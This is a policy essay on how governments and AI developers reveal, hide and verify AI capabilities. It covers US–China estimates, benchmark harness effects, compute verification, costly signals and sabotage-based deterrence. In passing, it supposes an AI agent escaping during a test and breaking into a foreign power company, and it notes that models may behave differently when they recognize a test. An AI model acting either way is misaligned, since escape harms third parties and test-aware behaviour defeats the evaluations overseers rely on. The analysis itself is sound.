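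A British partner makes such a result somewhat more credible, since Britain has less at stake in whether American or Chinese models lead. But AISI needs companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models, and this has affected how it reports results. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models, identified only by colors such as Red and Purple. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, based on tests of more than 30 models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. A competitor could learn from these reports how fast the field was moving, but not who was ahead. The institute's later reports on Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 named the models, so they could do more to correct a false belief or provoke a response.

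### From test scores to political claims

Politicians often quote the size of the gap between American and Chinese models without the tests behind it. Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick in August that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind", and gave this as a reason to appoint a permanent CAISI director quickly. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, put the gap at roughly three to eight months and argued that American defenders should use the time to patch their software. A smaller estimate strengthens the case for urgency and weakens the claim that current policy is working. Neither man cited a measurement that would settle the size of the gap, which may have changed since CAISI's May report.

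Officials also make claims about how a rival got its abilities. In July 2026 the administration suspected Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions if it found that Chinese developers had done so. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for this, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), China's state-run Global Times quoted a researcher at a Chinese government institute who attributed the accusations to American politicians' anxiety. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on abilities extracted from American models. Part of that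 report is classified, so outsiders can't weigh all of its evidence.

This argument matters for the race because it affects how much progress people expect from China. Two models with identical scores are equally useful today, however their developers made them, but a developer that mainly copies another company will find it hard to overtake it, while one with its own innovations might pull ahead. Officials cannot tell from CAISI's benchmarks which kind of developer made a model. An American official who wrongly believed that Kimi K3 was a copy would underestimate China's future progress, while one who wrongly dismissed the evidence of copying would overestimate it and might call for an American sprint when better protection against distillation would have been enough.

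### Why a state hides or shows a capability

Political scientists have studied a similar choice about whether to reveal secret weapons. Revealing a weapon can deter an enemy, but it also helps the enemy prepare. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) suggests that governments should first consider whether they have anything else that could do the same job, and how easily the enemy could counter the capability once it knew about it. A government should hide a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, but it can reveal a replaceable one if the enemy would be slow to respond. A longer study, *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020), finds the same pattern in long peacetime competitions.

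American behavior in the Cold War fits this. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. When spies revealed the secret, the Soviets countered the tracking, and the Americans took years to recover some of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This release was less risky because the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist the expense and trouble of changing their communications.

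The same reasoning suggests that governments will treat different AI capabilities differently. A list of unpatched flaws in a rival's software is useless once the rival sees it, so a government that means to exploit the flaws will keep the list secret. A model's general skill at finding flaws is harder to counter. A rival that learns of it can patch faster but can't make the model less skilled, so its main response is to build a better model of its own. Whether it is safe to reveal such a skill therefore depends on how fast the rival can catch up, which is hard to predict from Green and Long's examples of submarines and radio intercepts. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange about Green and Long's article, discusses the further risk that the technology will spread.

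A state can also reveal what it can do while hiding how. Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145* that a government might show that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the technical data secret. The two institutes that assessed Kimi K3 did something similar, perhaps unintentionally. To show how far behind the Chinese model was, they published how often the best American models could take full control of the target software. This gave Beijing an official measure of American hacking ability, but not the names of the models or the methods they used.

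Governments sometimes want to mislead their rivals about their own technology. Green and Long write that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to defeat the aircraft. A government that values this kind of deception has a reason to resist any rule requiring complete disclosure.

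The choice looks different in a crisis. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, model a confrontation between an aggressor and a defender, neither of which knows the other's full strength. They find three situations in which revealing a secret capability pays:

- The state uses the revelation as a substitute for direct military pressure. The rival raises its estimate of the state's power and is more likely to back down.
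- The rival is willing to take large risks, and the revelation persuades it that pushing the crisis into war would not bring the gains it expects.
- The state has done badly in a smaller war elsewhere, and uses the new technology to stop rivals from concluding that it is weak.

Suppose an aggressor values victory at 100 and expects losses of 40 from a war, whether or not it wins. It attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40 percent. It believes the chance is 50 percent because it doesn't know about the defender's new weapon. When the defender reveals the weapon, the aggressor lowers its estimate to 35 percent and doesn't attack. But if the aggressor could raise its chances to 45 percent with a year's work on countermeasures, the revelation delays the attack by only a year. If the defender had revealed the weapon a year before the crisis, the aggressor could have had the countermeasures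 ready in time, and the defender would have gained nothing.

In all three situations the state wants its rival to think it is stronger, so it has no reason to correct a rival that already overestimates it. Khrushchev had no wish to tell Americans that he had four missile launchers, and a Chinese or American leader whose AI program was in trouble would have just as little reason to announce it. States left to themselves will therefore tend to correct underestimates but not the overestimates that could push a rival to hurry or attack. A rival should also be suspicious of a demonstration soon after a defeat, when a weak state has the most to gain from a bluff.

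### Telling a rival on purpose

Governments that want to avoid such errors can agree in advance to exchange information. Diplomats call such an agreement a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces states' uncertainty about each other without limiting their arms. Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and invitations to watch military exercises.

The Vienna Document, which European and North American states first adopted in 1990, is the most developed example. Its members tell each other every year how many troops and major weapons they have and where. Under the 2011 version, a state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops, and invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. If a neighbor does something unusual and worrying, a state can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

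The document is politically but not legally binding, and its weaknesses would probably reappear in any version for AI. For their 2017 Zapad exercise, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just below the level that requires observers, while Western officials believed the real number was several times higher. A reporting threshold for large training runs would create a similar temptation to under-report. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to ask Russia about the forces gathering on its border, and Russia didn't answer. The request could not stop a government that had decided on war, but Russia's refusal was at least a warning, which Ukraine would not have had without a duty to reply.

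A similar exchange for AI might include the number of advanced chips in each country's largest data centers, notice of the biggest training runs, and results on tests both sides had agreed on. It would be harder to set up than an exchange of military data because private companies hold most of this information, and American officials would have to ask companies such as OpenAI or Google for it.

In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on which confidence-building measures would suit AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the workshop's proposals: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises and attempts to break models, and shared datasets and evaluations. Companies or governments could carry them out. The participants preferred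 these measures to treaties because states can adopt them quickly, start small and change them as the technology changes.

A rival would learn the most about capability from two of the proposals, system cards and shared evaluations. Shoker and colleagues recognize that states dislike revealing their abilities, but argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for companies to share the first and withhold the second. That works for a method of labeling AI-made images but less well for an evaluation, since a test for dangerous abilities also reveals skill. A shared test would be useful even if each side kept its scores private, since both governments would at least know what the other meant by "dangerous". System cards would help less unless they began to cover cost and scale.

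The participating organizations named in the workshop's report include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several American and British research groups, but no Chinese developer or institute. The workshop's list reflects what people at Western companies and universities thought they could offer, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese government would accept or believe those offers.

### The talks of 2025 and 2026

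In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states could take part in the first session, in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue did not create a duty to exchange capability data, but the panel's first report published a comparison that neither Washington nor Beijing had written. It estimated that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Computing power is only one input to AI capability, and the figures can't include clusters that nobody has found, so they may offer only limited reassurance to Americans who believe that China is about to pull ahead.

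Progress at other meetings was similarly modest. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents at their June summit in France, but left the group's reporting framework for AI developers out of their declarations. In July a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks internationally, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed to base in Shanghai. If American evaluators joined the testing initiative, it could lead to the kind of shared measure that participants in the 2023 workshop had in mind. So far the United States and China have mostly been building separate institutions.

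The most relevant agreement came from the meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026. On the day the talks ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had not signed a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Both governments then issued statements promising a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The English texts of the two statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence",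 where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

Neither text defines an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

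An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might, without a warning, think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. A prompt call could persuade it otherwise, if it believed the caller. But Beijing would not learn from the call how far ahead American developers were, and it might infer from the incident that they had a more capable model than it had thought. The talks on assessing models could do more to correct beliefs about the gap, because governments that agree on how to test a model can describe its abilities in the same terms, though they would still have to decide whether to show each other the results.

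## Can a rival check what it is told?

Two governments that agreed on a test could still get very different scores from the same model if they set it up differently. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one test setup and 70.3 percent in another. Both scores are correct, so a rival that heard only one of them could badly misjudge OpenAI without anyone having lied.

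### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves. To score 100 percent, it must finish every level at least as efficiently as a typical person seeing the game for the first time.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, connects models to the games in two ways, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted setup, the developer's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work.

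*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of the scores below. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model without naming the setup. This figure is presumably from the adapted setup, because it is far above the model's standard score.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
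| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic leads in the standard setup and OpenAI in the adapted one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had argued in July that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. Both arguments are sound. A rival should use the standard scores to rank developers, since all are tested in the same way, but the adapted score to judge what OpenAI could do tomorrow, because OpenAI would use its own best software.

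Scores also depend on computing effort, more in some setups than in others. GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum, while its adapted score stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level. The maximum-effort run was the cheapest of the standard runs, at about $26,000, so a rival could not have inferred the effort level from a run's cost. Effort can also change which model appears to be ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 led the independent Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting but only tied at the next one down.

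Mixing setups can exaggerate a trend as well as a gap. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent eight weeks later, but the July score came from the standard setup and the September one from the adapted setup. On the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, a very large improvement that still leaves the benchmark far from solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without naming the setup in that sentence. Readers who looked further could have found the lower score, since ARC Prize published both on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

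Leaked test questions can also inflate a score. Mowshowitz raises this possibility about GPT-6.2 Astra's first place on TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgment. A much better score on a benchmark's public questions than on its private ones suggests a leak but doesn't prove it, because the public questions may be easier. Private questions can leak too, since testers who run a closed model have to send the questions to its developer's servers. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

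### Best performance and reliability

Many famous AI results show what a model can do at its best, but a rival may care more about what it can do every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both by testing 18 models six times on each of 544 questions. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

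Suppose a model answers one question correctly on five of its six tries. Its single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83 percent. If a tester draws four of the six answers at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 100 percent, because only one answer is wrong. The chance that all four are correct is

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 33 percent

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. A developer could truthfully report any of these three figures as the model's performance.

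The strictest measure groups the questions into families of four close variants and requires four correct answers to each variant, or sixteen in all. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2 and 63.0 percent, so the gap between the models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. If errors were independent, the sixteen-answer scores would be about 70 percent for Astra and 23 percent for Opus. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. A rival therefore can't calculate a model's reliability from its single-try score and would need the results of the repeated tries.

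At the other extreme, when a model needed only one correct answer out of sixteen, all 18 models scored between 98.5 and 100 percent. A competitor that saw only those scores would think the weakest model was about as good as the strongest, although their reliability scores were 18.6 and 92.4 percent.

An AI system's best performance matters most when someone can easily check its output. Nearly all of OpenAI's agents could fail on the Navier–Stokes problem as long as one path led to a proof that a computer could verify. The same is true of finding software flaws, because an attacker can try a thousand ideas and keep the one that works. Reliability matters more when an error does its damage before anyone notices, as it could in air defense. A government that heard about the proof and concluded that its rival could hand its air defense over to AI would form a competitive misperception, even though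 what it heard was true.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development, so the scores probably understate how reliable these models are on ordinary easy tasks. The models also worked without tools and answered each question in a single exchange. The results are better evidence that the two kinds of performance can differ than of how often a model would fail at a particular job.

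### Why a public score is a lower bound

A genuine published score, like a truthful claim to investors, is a lower bound on what a developer can do. The developer may have a better internal model, or know how to get more out of the same one. But a score could overstate what the developer can do if the test questions leaked, or if the developer ran the test many times and reported a lucky result.

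A score can be far below the developer's real capability even without an internal model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company got much better results by letting the model retain its reasoning and condense old material. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by outside researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that made the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan moves. On the benchmark's public games, the model's score rose from 13.33 to 95.35 percent with no change to its weights. Some of that gain, but not most of it, came from rerunning the games that had gone badly and keeping the better score. A rival that trusted the official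 score would have missed an ability the model already had.

Rivals can check even less about internal models. They know how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of Fable 5.2 in November 2026 only because Anthropic chose to publish the scores. More often they have to guess from rumors. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus describes how prominent commentators drew sweeping conclusions about Astra while OpenAI was still testing it internally. One wrote that humanity had crossed "a one-way threshold". Marcus agreed that the model was amazing, but thought the commentators had mistaken a remarkable part for the whole.

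A rival can use a developer's usual delay between building and releasing a model to estimate roughly what the developer is holding back. This method fails when the developer changes that delay, for example by withholding a model because it is dangerous, so the estimate is likely to be least accurate for the models that matter most.

### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator can narrow this uncertainty, but how much depends on its access. With only the public product, it can test what customers get, but safeguards will hide some abilities and can affect even harmless tests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a few of Kelly and colleagues' questions, which lowered its reliability score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. To measure what the model can do, an evaluator needs a version without those safeguards, the developer's best software and enough computing power to run long attempts.

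Even then, an evaluator learns only about the model it receives. To judge how far the developer has progressed, it also needs access to internal models, records of earlier test runs and staff who can explain what the records leave out. If a developer ran a test forty times and reported the best score, an evaluator might discover this from the logs, but might never find out if it could only run the model. CAISI's tests of Chinese models had the same limit.

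Contact with staff became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute its account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

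The public record does not show which account is right, but the dispute could affect how much evaluators learn in either case. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If employees now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, evaluators will miss things that no benchmark would reveal. Even if OpenAI is right, developers need clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators, because without them careful employees will say less than such rules would allow.

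A rival also has to believe the evaluator's findings, so one option is to let the rival supply the questions. Beijing, for example, could give a trusted evaluator a sealed set of problems, and the evaluator could run them on an American model and return only the scores. This would make leakage unlikely, and the choice of test could not favor the developer. However, the developer could still submit a model that isn't its best.

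### Counting chips from outside

Analysts can make some estimates of a developer's computing capacity without its cooperation. Satellite images show a data center's size, cooling equipment and electrical connections. An analyst can use these to estimate how much power the site can use, then multiply that by the amount of computing its chips do per unit of power. Figures for chip production and sales provide a second check.

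*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

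The type of chip matters because errors multiply. Suppose images suggest that one site can draw 30 percent as much power as another. If the first site's chips do half as much work per watt, it has only 15 percent of the second's computing capacity. If a third of its halls are also empty, it has 10 percent. An analyst who looked only at the buildings would overestimate the first site's relative capacity by a factor of three.

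Epoch AI's figure doesn't depend on trusting a Chinese company, but it compares two sites rather than two countries. A Chinese developer could spread its work over several sites or rent chips abroad. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing, or reveal better methods like those that let DeepSeek's V3 get more out of a small amount of computing.

Satellites can't detect stolen technology either. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on strategy under uncertainty, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that spent years inside American infrastructure before it was discovered in 2023. The essay argues that a state can't be sure what a rival has taken, or even how much its own agencies know. A country with fewer chips than its rival might still have a copy of the rival's best model.

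### Verification between states

Several proposals would let states check how a rival uses its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Most of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

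In one version of the idea, each state declares its large data centers and what each is used for. A sealed device records samples of the data going in and out of the chips. Inspectors pick some samples at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work. If the owner declared that the chips were serving customers but they were training a new model, the results won't match the recorded data.

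Sampling can catch large violations with little effort. If a fraction *f* of the work is falsely declared and inspectors repeat *n* random samples, their chance of finding at least one false sample is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 60 samples, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a state that misdeclares 5 percent of its work, but only a 26 percent chance if it misdeclares 0.5 percent. Sampling cannot reveal a data center that the state never declared, so inspectors would still need satellite images and production records to look for hidden chips.

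These methods verify how much computing a state used and roughly for what. They work well for one of the national measures that Pruet and colleagues proposed in 2026, the rate at which a country can keep producing model output, but less well for a limit on capability. To check the limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed, an inspector would need to run the model on an agreed text, and the owner would worry about what else the inspector learned. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* favors "structured transparency", in which rivals verify agreed facts and keep the rest hidden. For example, a computer could report only whether a model was above or below a limit, but both sides would first have to trust that computer.

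### Signals a bluffer would not send

Where inspection isn't possible, a rival can look for costly signals, which are actions that a bluffer would lose too much by copying. Suppose Halden gains 10 units if competitors believe that its model found the 300 hospital flaws by itself. It offers a demonstration in which outsiders choose new programs that morning and watch the model work with no staff present. If the claim is true, Halden loses 3 units by giving the demonstration, mostly in lost time. If thirty engineers did much of the work, it loses 15, because the model will fail in public. Halden gains by making the offer only if its claim is true, so competitors can believe the claim.

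The signal fails if faking it becomes cheap. If Halden could hide the engineers in another building for a total cost of 8 units, a bluffer would gain from the demonstration too, and competitors would learn nothing from it. A signal is credible when it costs dishonest developers more than honest ones. Spending on data centers is therefore a poor signal of capability, since a company that is behind and desperate may spend as much as one that is ahead.

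Releasing a model's weights provides excellent evidence of what the model can do, because outsiders can test it and soon expose an exaggerated claim. They can also look for abilities that the developer never demonstrated. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compressed to run on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. One of the selected entries used weights that had further training, so the original model doesn't account for the whole result, but a competitor with the weights can also train them further.

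Releasing a model's weights is much weaker evidence of where the developer stands. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 6 units in users and prestige. A leading company with nothing better to sell would lose 10 units of revenue by giving its model away, so it keeps the weights private. A company with a stronger internal model ready for sale might lose only 4, and a struggling company with few customers might lose 2, so both would release. A rival that saw the weights could not tell whether the developer was hiding a breakthrough or had little to lose. Alex Stamos expressed this uncertainty about Chinese developers after GLM-5.2.

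### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to keep any country from racing to superintelligence, and that threat depends on seeing what rivals are doing. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system modeled on nuclear deterrence. No state would make a bid for dominance through AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missiles.

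AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. The signs they can observe most easily, such as chips and data centers, may not reveal a better algorithm. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Research takes place at many companies and sites, which makes it harder for intelligence agencies to monitor. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its technology, so it could itself provoke a crisis.

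Misjudging a rival's AI program could be disastrous in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss the real project and respond too late. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took 88 hours from start to finish, which supports the worry about responding too late. A foreign analyst probably could not have told the agents doing that work apart from ordinary work in the same data centers.

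The proposal anticipates some of this. According to AI Frontiers, it predicts that espionage and sabotage will be relatively easy, and says states should develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones. It also suggests that AI could help with verification in the far future, when development may need fewer or less concentrated computers. AI Frontiers objects that the tools might arrive too late.

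A stronger version of their reply is that deterrence doesn't need perfect observation. Let *G* be what a state would gain from a secret project that succeeded, *L* what it would lose if a rival found and destroyed the project, and *q* the chance of discovery. The state does better not to try if

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss is four times the gain, a 20 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a state. A race to superintelligence would probably need large data centers and thousands of people, so a chance of at least 20 percent seems plausible. But if a state thought that success would bring permanent dominance, it would see the gain as enormous, and deterring it would take a much higher chance of discovery.

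This reply deals with missed projects better than with false alarms. Suppose rivals watch 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are real bids for dominance. Their spies flag 80 percent of the real bids and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. That makes 8 correct alarms and 19 false ones. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about 70 percent of the time. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these mistakes, but the state might then act too late. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has less to lose by racing.

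A threat of sabotage also makes voluntary disclosure less believable. AI Frontiers points out that a state with an advanced project would have good reason to spread false information that it was behind. A state that really was behind would say the same thing, so rivals could learn nothing from such statements. Countries that deter rivals by threatening sabotage would therefore need inspections most when their own threats had made the data centers most secret.

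## What do secrecy, free speech and competition law rule out?

Secrecy, free speech and competition law can each limit disclosure, but none of them blocks every kind. A rival that inspects a data center to check a claim may also learn what to steal there or where to attack. Developers give this risk as one reason for publishing little. American companies can also challenge a disclosure rule in court as compelled speech or a seizure of their trade secrets. If they share the same facts privately with competitors instead, they may break competition law.

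### What spies and imitators could use

A spy could use capability data to choose a target. If Halden reported that an internal model had doubled the speed of its research, foreign intelligence services would know to target Halden's model weights. An attacker would gain more from the details of a dangerous test, such as the flaws a model had found or the method that got past the model's safeguards.

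Learning that a method works may be enough for competitors to copy it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, with charts showing that it scored higher when it reasoned for longer. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been pursuing the idea, so outsiders can't tell how much the charts helped.

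Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that transparency rules can't protect AI laboratories from espionage. Dario Amodei had proposed a federal law requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and precautions. Arnold considers this far too weak, because the laboratories are run like ordinary technology companies while foreign intelligence services target them. The essay cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware uses.

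This is a good argument for better security, but it doesn't show that disclosure makes laboratories less secure. None of the weaknesses Arnold describes depends on a published test result. Arnold would also require transparency from developers of intermediate-risk models, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. Only high-risk models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets. Rivals would most like to know about those models, and developers would mainly have to report on them confidentially.

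The threat of theft can even be a reason for confidential reporting, because officials can't help guard a model they don't know exists. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about American internal models than American officials do. It mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of the company's AI designs.

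Delaying a public release lowers the risk further. Details of a software flaw are much less useful to attackers once users have installed the patch, and a method is no use to imitators who have already found it themselves. But rivals keep acting on their false beliefs during the delay. If Halden had disclosed the work of its thirty engineers six months late, its competitor would already have started the early training run.

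Combining several developers' results hides who is ahead, but it can also mislead. If five developers score 60, 62, 65, 70 and 93 on a test and an agency publishes only the average, 70, the developer that scored 70 might conclude that its competitors had scored about the same, when one was far ahead. An average of only two developers' scores doesn't hide them from each other, because each can work out the other's score from the average and its own.

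### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) attributes the shortage of arms agreements to a trade-off. A state will sign only if inspections are thorough enough to catch cheating. But thorough inspections may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war, so the inspected state may be safer refusing. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without revealing too much.

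One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but still obstructed the inspectors, who were also learning about the security forces that kept Saddam Hussein in power. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed some of the security forces' buildings.

The trade-off can be put in numbers by extending the example of inspectors who repeat random samples of a data center's work. If each sample also has a chance *r* of giving away a valuable secret, the chance that *n* samples expose at least one is

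1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Suppose 5 percent of the work is falsely declared and the inspected state will accept at most a 10 percent chance of exposing a secret. If *r*, the chance that a single sample exposes one, is 1 percent, the state can allow only 10 samples, which would catch a cheat 40 percent of the time. The rival might well refuse such a weak check. If tools that hide irrelevant details from inspectors cut *r* to 0.1 percent, the state can allow 105 samples, and the chance of catching a cheat rises above 99 percent. Such tools can therefore make an agreement possible even if the two sides trust each other no more than before.

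AI makes the trade-off harder because the same chips can switch between serving customers and training a model. An inspector can count missiles without seeing how they were designed, but counting chips reveals little about what they are used for, so the inspector has to examine the work itself.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the Open Skies Treaty limited what inspectors could see. The treaty let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country could check before takeoff that an aircraft carried only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolutions, or could supply the aircraft itself. Even with these safeguards, the United States left in 2020, partly because it accused Russia of using the images to plan attacks on infrastructure, and Russia left the next year.

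Rivals can still develop verification tools together before either side agrees to an inspection. Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are riskier, because they could leak weapons knowledge to the other side. As a precedent, they cite the United States' decision in the early 1960s to share basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

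### Trade secrets and public records

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A released model's test score rarely qualifies, because customers can run the test themselves. The cost of training the model, the computing power used and the scores of unreleased models are much more likely to qualify.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Rivals can therefore see that something is missing, which Milgrom's skeptical buyer had to know before drawing conclusions from a seller's silence.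 But the developer initially decides what counts as a secret, and competitors can't check whether it decided honestly.

Reports held by an agency have strong protection against public requests. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' complaints and summaries of internal models' risks from the state's public records law. If Congress created a federal reporting duty, the Freedom of Information Act's existing exemption would protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the reports. The Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now qualifies if a company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even without proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

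A promise to keep a report secret can also stop officials from using it to correct a rival's false belief. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that releasing a pesticide maker's product data could be a taking of property that required compensation if the government had promised to keep the data secret, but not if the company had submitted it knowing the government might publish it. Legislators who want to be able to publish capability reports later should therefore say so before they collect any.

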